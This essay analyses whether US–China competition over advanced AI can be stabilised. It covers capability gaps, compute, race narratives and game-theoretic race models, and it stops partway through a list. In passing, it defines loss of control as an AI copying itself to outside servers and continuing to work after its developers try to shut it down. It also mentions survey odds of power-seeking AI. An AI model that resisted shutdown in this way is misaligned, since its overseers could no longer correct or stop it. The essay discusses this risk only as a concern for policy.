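# Could a US–China standoff over advanced AI be stabilised, and could nonproliferation norms apply to AGI?

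## The competition, and what stability would mean

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in developing artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. Their companies compete for customers and researchers, and their governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Some officials and analysts on each side fear what the other would do with a large enough lead. Stabilising this rivalry would mean letting it continue without war, sabotage or careless development. Whether that is possible depends first on how close the two countries are in AI development and on what each thinks it could lose.

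Much of the fear concerns systems that nobody has clearly built yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, such as a single system that could replace a competent accountant, a programmer and a lawyer. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that designs in a week a drug or a weapon that the best laboratories would need years to find. (Since September 2026 US officials have also used "super intelligence" loosely, for AI in general.) Definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), requires performance at the level of the most competent humans. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), each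 contributor used their own definition, though most combined human-level results with breadth and some autonomy. Forecasts also vary. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, put the chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has arrived.

Compute means the chips and computing work that developers use to train and run AI models. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Training produces the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, so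 a spy who copied it would have the result of the whole training run. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Loss of control, which has not yet happened, means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop, for example by copying itself to outside servers and continuing to work after they tried to shut it down.

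### How far apart the two countries are

The strongest American models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In China the leading developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, but their ranking changes often. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Anyone who wanted to monitor or slow China's progress would therefore have no single laboratory to target.

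Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data, which run to December 2025, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026).

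Other reports make the two countries sound nearly equal. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily claimed in October that the gap was at a record low of around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Gaps measured in percentages and in months can both be right, because a percentage depends on where a scale puts its zero. In the Epoch data, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3. That is less than 6 percent lower, but Epoch AI (2026) equates a gap of only eight points with the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Months are the more useful unit, but if the leader speeds up, the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability.

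It is much less clear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. CAISI found it widening in the spring of 2026, while an independent index by the firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found it narrowing, with leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projected that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tasks. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but fell well short in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity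 and software development, so an index that gives more weight to mathematics will show a smaller gap.

Kimi K3 illustrates how much this matters. Within hours of its launch, it took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, a widely followed public ranking. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how the model performed when British and American government testers had it carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers called their results preliminary, and they had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures reflect what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

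All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If a laboratory keeps a stronger system for its own use, no public index will include it, so there may be suspicion even when the published numbers are good. The scores also don't measure price or use. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model in five of seven tests. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese models were already in wide use across the American economy. The same report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. If that is right, a short lag is weak evidence of how fast China would advance without American models to learn from.

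The American lead looks much larger in compute. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts Google's share alone at roughly a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million H100s. Chinese owners shared the remaining 29 percent with every other company and government in the world.

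That estimate misses some chips, and Huawei is the only Chinese manufacturer it covers. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents using their peak speed, without accounting for memory or software, so Epoch AI regards the result as approximate and most accurate for training. It also measures who owns the chips, not how they are used. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is used by organisations other than the top laboratories, and OpenAI used only about half of its own compute in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. A national total therefore overstates the compute either country puts into its next frontier model, by an amount that nobody outside the companies knows well.

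In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds weak support for the common claims that China's engineers, data or electricity will let it catch up anyway. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for a shortage of chips, which Qian considers the real constraint. Her larger point is that people in Washington still describe China as catching up, even though evaluations have put it behind for a year. When she asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

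### Why governments care

The economic argument is the simplest. More than half the participants in the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Economic growth might follow, though sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and daily practice, all of which are slow. Governments can worry about relying on a rival's technology without settling that dispute. The House committees' report compares Chinese AI models with the Huawei telecommunications equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense.

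Military planners expect AI to automate more of warfare and to shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. In cyber operations, AI models can already carry out a long attack on a simulated network by themselves. The attack simulated in the Kimi K3 assessment would take a human expert about 20 hours. One American model completed it in six of ten attempts, another in seven, and Kimi K3 in one. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so these results do not show that the models could break into a well-guarded ministry.

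Unlike most other strategic technologies, AI may speed up its own development. AI systems help engineers write code and run experiments that lead to better AI systems, which then help more with the next generation. If each round came faster than the last, the result would be what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all claimed that their models accelerate their research. Whether the loop would keep accelerating is an open question, since chips and factories take time to build. If it did, a rival seven months behind, who would be a close competitor in an ordinary industry, might be unable to catch up.

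A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear powers. Even a big lead is not decisive while a rival can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Those who take the possibility seriously imagine a superintelligence that finds an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike can destroy them, or one that designs a missile defence that lets no missile through.

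The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, does not believe that a lead in AI would let one state disarm the other. The attacker would have to succeed against nearly every weapon at once, without ever having rehearsed under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, cut command systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Others hold that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Fearon's argument is strong against a sudden, disarming strike, since the defender's measures are cheap by comparison and many already exist. It is less reassuring about what leaders will do. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, and a government could act on a false belief in its rival's coming dominance as readily as on a true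 one.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on the subject disagree about what stability means. The editors of the essays by Kreps and colleagues note that the word generally refers to conflict between states. *Stability*, from the American institute RAND, describes a research programme that aims to prevent great-power war over advanced AI and, more broadly, to avoid "catastrophic instability" on the way to AGI. The word covers at least three conditions, and a rivalry can meet one of them without meeting the others.

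Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It holds if a government that suspects an attack may be coming still sees waiting as better than hitting the other side's data centres or missiles. Race stability is a condition in which neither side gains by speeding up its own development. The relevant decisions concern budgets, training runs and safety tests, and they build up over months. Two countries could be quite safe from surprise attack and still drive each other to ever faster development, much as two nuclear powers with secure arsenals can go on building missiles. The third condition is a low risk of losing control of the systems themselves. It depends partly on engineering, and it could fail even in peacetime with only one developer left.

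Policies often help with one of these and harm another. Secrecy, for example, favours crisis stability. A laboratory that hides its work and locks down its networks makes its weights harder to steal, and Mueller lists concealing AGI facilities among the measures that can make an attack look unlikely to succeed. But the rival then has to guess at the laboratory's progress, and if it suspects a hidden lead, it has a reason to hurry. Secrecy also shuts out independent researchers who might have noticed a dangerous fault.

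Experts also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in the long period before AGI, when governments are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers that fast competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as the systems become more powerful. Kreps's argument depends on the race being transparent as well as fast. Most of the benefit she describes comes from the transparency, and competitors in a hurry have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

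A larger American lead could also reduce one risk while raising another. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the lead over China limits how much American companies can slow down, so widening it (by chip export controls, for instance) would give them more time for safety work. But to Beijing, a widening lead could look like the approach of a decisive American advantage, which could weaken crisis stability just when American developers were being more careful. Some measures involve less of this trade-off. The channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 for alerting each other to serious AI incidents could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it would leave both sides as free to race as before.

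## Whether the competition is an arms race

Political scientists speak of an arms race when rival states build up their military power in response to each other. The underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe. If one side adds warships or missiles, the other adds its own, which gives the first a reason to build more. An arms race has no set end point. The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades expanding or improving their nuclear arsenals, and neither reached a point at which it had won and could stop. Scholars disagree about whether arms races make war more likely.

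On this definition, both states must be building military power, and each must be doing so because of the other. Much of the competition in AI fails at least one of these tests. If Alibaba cuts its prices to take customers from OpenAI, that is commercial competition, even though the companies come from rival states. *AI and Arms Races*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CEPA, describes most of the contest as commercial competition, in which companies work for profit and the most reliable measures of who is ahead are revenue and market share.

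Countries in a race to adopt AI try to put the technology to use faster than their rivals, in factories, hospitals or armies. A country could win with models it did not invent. A sprint to superintelligence would be a national effort to build it first, in the belief that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Because such a sprint would end when one side succeeded, a government might accept large risks for a short time in order to win. People use the word "race" for both. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people have talked about an AI race for years, and that for most of that time they did not necessarily mean a race for world domination.

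*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The scholars it covers tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Some prefer the term "technology race", and one study compares the rivalry with the American and Soviet space programmes, which were pursued partly for prestige. The scholars accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military AI.

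The military analyst Paul Scharre was more sceptical. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he wrote that there was no AI arms race, though he warned that believing in one could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing. The Pentagon's budget request for AI has since grown, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and contractors cited China when they pressed for more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Lawfare, has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems because, he says, military AI will be a race in which "speed wins".

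That looks like one side of an arms race, but the other side is harder to establish because China publishes much less about its military spending. Even US military spending on AI is modest. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put it at roughly 1% of the defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military organisation learns to use the technology.

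### What the United States is trying to win

The clearest American call for a sprint to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report's top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, modelled on the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy, and that most of Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China.

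AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argued in April 2025 that the United States was moving towards a Manhattan Project for AI. Its evidence included new export controls on chips and the Stargate Project, a data-centre venture whose investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. The larger sum shows how much capital AI attracts, but Stargate is a private venture whose data centres can serve ordinary customers, whereas the Manhattan Project was a government programme to build an atomic bomb.

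Politicians of both parties talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the country was in "an arms race with China", and senators from each party who wanted to win it. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and declared in the first line that the United States was competing for "global dominance". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects that the government is treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

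The measures in the plan fit a race to adopt AI better than a sprint. The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, buy more AI for the government and spread American technology abroad. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China with conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not raced consistently. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is consistent with either a trade war or a superintelligence project.

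The heads of the leading companies are more explicit. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the advantage the United States had after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the belief that the first to reach AGI will gain a lasting lead drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If anyone in the United States is racing to AGI, it is these companies. The government encourages them and removes obstacles, but it has no publicly known national AGI programme.

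### What China is trying to win

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Its later policy has focused on applying AI. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer considers the most comprehensive blueprint of the national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through Chinese industry, most urgently to strengthen the economy and address the country's demographic problems. China's main economic planning body compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet in an article in the state newspaper People's Daily. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something much more modest than a machine that could disarm a rival.

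A serious state-led effort to build AGI would require central control of the country's compute, and Beijing has made no concerted move to establish it. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had raised around $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project and said that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon.

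Some evidence does suggest an arms race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that the Chinese government had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The investment could fund ordinary adoption of AI as easily as a race, but the travel advice suggests that Beijing regards these leaders' knowledge as a national asset.

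Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. They don't agree with each other, or with Silicon Valley, on what it is or how to reach it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

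Limited resources also shape these views. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on compute when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. Some of China's apparent restraint may therefore come from a lack of chips and capital, and could weaken if it had more of them.

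China has shown signs of more interest in advanced AI since late 2025. In October 2025, NBC News ran a report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence against their own view that China is not obviously racing. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer describes the wording as cautious, and one phrase in a long plan is weak evidence that China is racing to build AGI. It is still a change from the AI+ Initiative, because AGI now appears in the main document that sets the Chinese state's priorities.

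### Who built the story of a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the narrative of a US–China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He begins with the evidence about Chinese aims. A race needs at least two competitors, and if China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal, there is only one. The actual race is among American companies, which cite the threat of Chinese AGI when they want permits, contracts or lighter regulation. He calls the story dangerous because it discourages cooperation and could bring about the race it describes.

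Transformer's article, which draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, gives examples from nearly a decade. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned in the Senate about a Facebook privacy scandal, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

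The examples show that the story was useful to the people who told it, but it could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. Companies were also not its only source. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces much of that narrative to officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security and to a contest of ideologies. The alarm in Washington also began with a real document, the Chinese plan of 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh had himself acknowledged, in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018, with Cave), that the talk of a race reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's stated ambition to lead.

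His argument is therefore most convincing against the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that the two countries compete hard for technological leadership, which he accepts. The larger story of a race is vague enough that two administrations have cited it for opposing policies. Officials under President Biden cited it when they restricted chip sales to China, and officials under President Trump have cited it when they argued that China should run its AI on American chips.

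### How much public evidence can settle

A government planning a secret sprint would not announce it in a five-year plan. Rendall and colleagues allow for this by judging only what China does "in public". One reply, in the AI Frontiers article, is that a superintelligence project would need so much computing equipment and electricity, and so many well-known researchers, that foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice. This is fairly convincing for a huge new facility, but less so if a government quietly told existing companies to pool their chips and share their results, because that might look like ordinary commercial growth from outside.

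Many advocates of racing think that capabilities matter more than intentions, because a government can change its mind within weeks, while a rival that has fallen behind may need years to build data centres. They commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would gain nothing. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two countries, whatever it may be for others. A contributor to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, also expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, but concludes instead that the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage were decisive at once.

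The argument from capability also applies to how Beijing sees Washington. Chinese models trail American ones by months, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. An official in Beijing who judged by capabilities rather than intentions would have more reason for alarm than one in Washington, and would disregard Krishnan's remark that AGI is a distraction. If both governments reason this way, each has grounds to speed up, even if neither had planned a sprint.

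### Whether racing would be wise in any case

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would be a poor response even if the threat were real. The first of the three dangers they identify is that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. The second is war. A race could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and tempt a nuclear power that was falling behind to hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both governments could enter a conflict, each believing it would win.

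The third danger is loss of control. AGI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety, so a race favours whoever takes the least care. Secrecy would increase the danger by limiting public debate about the risks. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same danger in 2024 as an argument for racing. Like Amodei, he saw a lead as time that the leader could use for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that this argument assumes China would let the United States get that far without attacking, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little concern for the problem in the present administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a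 would-be dictator at home.

They also worry that talk of a race could start one. Even if China is not racing now, it may feel it has to once it believes the United States is. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo already sees a self-fulfilling prophecy, with American chip controls spurring Huawei and other Chinese companies to build their own supply chain.

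The three dangers depend to different degrees on what China does. China can overtake the United States only if it is racing too, or starts to. War is possible even if the United States races alone, because Beijing might fear the result. Loss of control requires no foreign rival, since a company that shortens safety tests to release a model before an American competitor runs the same risk as one that does so to beat China.

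## Why a race could make both sides take more risk

Two governments that both fear losing control of advanced AI could still speed up its development if each expects to lose more by waiting than by taking the risk. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens. A model lists the players, their options and the payoff, or value, each player assigns to every outcome. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own, though the outcome may be bad for all of them.

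*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful system, and each decides how much care to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a careless team can beat a more skilled one. If the winner has been too careless, the resulting disaster hurts everybody.

The danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each team minds a rival's success. A team that would be almost as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own has little reason to skimp on safety. Both effects are strongest when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

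*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger also grows when laboratories know how far along their rivals are. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead and both laboratories know it. The leader can spend about three months on safety tests, because if it took longer, its rival could skip its own tests and finish first. If the lead were two weeks, it could spend only two weeks on tests. A laboratory that knows nothing about its rivals may keep precautions that it would drop if it knew they were close.

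### A game with invented numbers

A small example shows how fear of catastrophe discourages racing while fear of losing encourages it. The United States and China compete for a prize worth 10, and each can hold back or race. If both make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. Each side loses an amount D in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 2% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 22% if both do. If p is that probability, each side's payoff is (1 − p) × its share of the prize − p × D.

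| Outcome for one side | Payoff | If D = 10 | If D = 50 | If D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4.9 − 0.02D | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| It races alone | 8 − 0.2D | 6 | −2 | −32 |
| Its rival races alone | −0.2D | −2 | −10 | −40 |
| Both race | 3.9 − 0.22D | 1.7 | −7.1 | −40.1 |

If the rival shows restraint, racing is the better choice when 8 − 0.2D is more than 4.9 − 0.02D, which means D is below about 17. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 3.9 − 0.22D is more than −0.2D, which means D is below 195.

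So if D is below about 17, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race, and at D = 10 each gets 1.7 instead of the 4.7 it would get if both held back. The chance of catastrophe rises from 2% to 22%, even though neither government is reckless or mistaken. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

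When D is between 17 and 195, the game is a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better chasing a hare alone. Similarly, each country restrains itself if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one the countries reach depends on trust. Restraint requires less trust when governments fear catastrophe more. At D = 20, a government should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below one in eight. At D = 50, it can accept a chance of up to about two in three.

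When D is above 195, restraint is best whatever the rival does. That threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. In the example, the loser gets no share of the prize but suffers no further harm. If a government thought that subordination to its rival would be a loss of 10, it would keep racing against a rival that was also racing until D passed 595. The lower threshold would stay at 17, because a government whose rival restrains itself is in no danger of being left behind.

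Many supporters of an AI race believe that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, disputes this, as does a later post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026). Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and expects states to put survival first, should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous. They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which cooperation is the better strategy for both.

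In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. At first each side gets 3 if both restrain themselves, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. They cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because even the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A state then does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on a claim they make outside the table, that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

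### Choosing before the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar division in their RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first and get a larger payoff than the other. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

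If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance, and it gains that improvement multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and accelerating raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The gain is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared cost is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 2, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt.

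The value of second place therefore matters as much as the size of the danger. If the loser could still use the technology widely and got 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.5, and a much smaller shared loss would make restraint stable. A government that expects AGI to spread quickly has less reason to race than one that expects the winner to keep it to itself.

AGI is unlikely to come from a single decision, so the RAND report also models the countries as choosing their pace in repeated rounds, earning returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if a steady pace earns more in those rounds, especially if AGI is far off. But accelerating may well earn more. Suppose a country that accelerates alone earns an extra half point per round, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If both countries must keep the pace they first chose,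 mutual restraint is stable only when the shared cost exceeds 6.5, rather than 2.

The threat of punishment can help. Each country could keep to the baseline pace as long as the other does, and accelerate permanently if the other cheats. When AGI is far enough away, this works as long as both countries are better off in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. It also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up.

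### Once the race has begun

Tan (2025, revised May 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. The paper assumes that a race is already under way and that each state must decide whether to deploy its AGI first or let its rival do so. More time for safety research makes success more likely, but a state that waits too long loses almost the entire prize to its rival.

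The invented game shows how the result comes about. If the probability of catastrophe when both states race were 20% instead of 22%, it would be the same as when only one does. A state whose rival races would then get 4 − 0.2D by racing too and −0.2D by holding back. Racing would be better by 4, whether D is 10 or 10 million. The catastrophe would be equally likely either way, so its size would not affect the choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

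In the paper's own terms, let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it is safe. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- **Leader:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)D

The term with D is the same in both payoffs, so leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this range, a state deploys a system even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first.

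With a deployment cost of 1 and an 80% chance of safety, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.75 when D is 10, and from 1.25 to 26.25 when D is 100. A worse catastrophe does not discourage deployment, but it widens the range in which deployment is a bad bet. With D at 100, a planner who cared about both countries would count the damage twice and wait until V reached 51.25.

Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that decides not to launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the stronger the case for waiting. In Tan's race, waiting gives no protection, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. The argument depends on that assumption, because it compares only deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys.

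The size of the catastrophe matters again if a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, and a larger one then encourages it to deploy. Suppose a government believes its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With D = 10, the extra safety is worth 1 to the government, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI brought no other benefit. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The governments most afraid of a disaster could be the quickest to act, and two rival governments could each believe they were the careful one. The formula also implies that a government that thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to let the rival deploy first.

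Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would slow the race. If an accident only makes governments expect a larger D, the cancellation still applies. But governments could also learn from an accident that their own systems are less safe than they thought. If π fell from 80% to 40%, the value at which a state deploys would double from 1.25 to 2.5. Even this would restrain the state only weakly, because it would be responding to a smaller chance of winning the prize, not to the harm.

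The paper proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first would require a developer to post a large sum in advance and lose it if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as the planner, the sum would have to be twice D. Tan admits that no company or state could afford this when D is the loss from global ruin, but a smaller sum would still help. The second would promise the loser part of the prize. With the numbers above and D = 10, a 40% share would be enough to remove the suicide region. But a winner with the kind of dominance Tan assumes could break its promise, and the loser could do little about it.

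### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and the public supports it. Critics say no state would find such a moratorium in its interest. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, warned that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's announcement that it would invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

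The preprint models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can each race or pause. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that pauses may still win. The outcome also depends on the size of the frontrunner's lead, how much more the winner gets than the loser, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

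Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

- **Preemption:** The two states race because each fears the other's advantage more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** Each state prefers a mutual pause but will race if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt.
- **Subversion:** The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Safe harmony:** The danger is so great that each state pauses whatever the other does.

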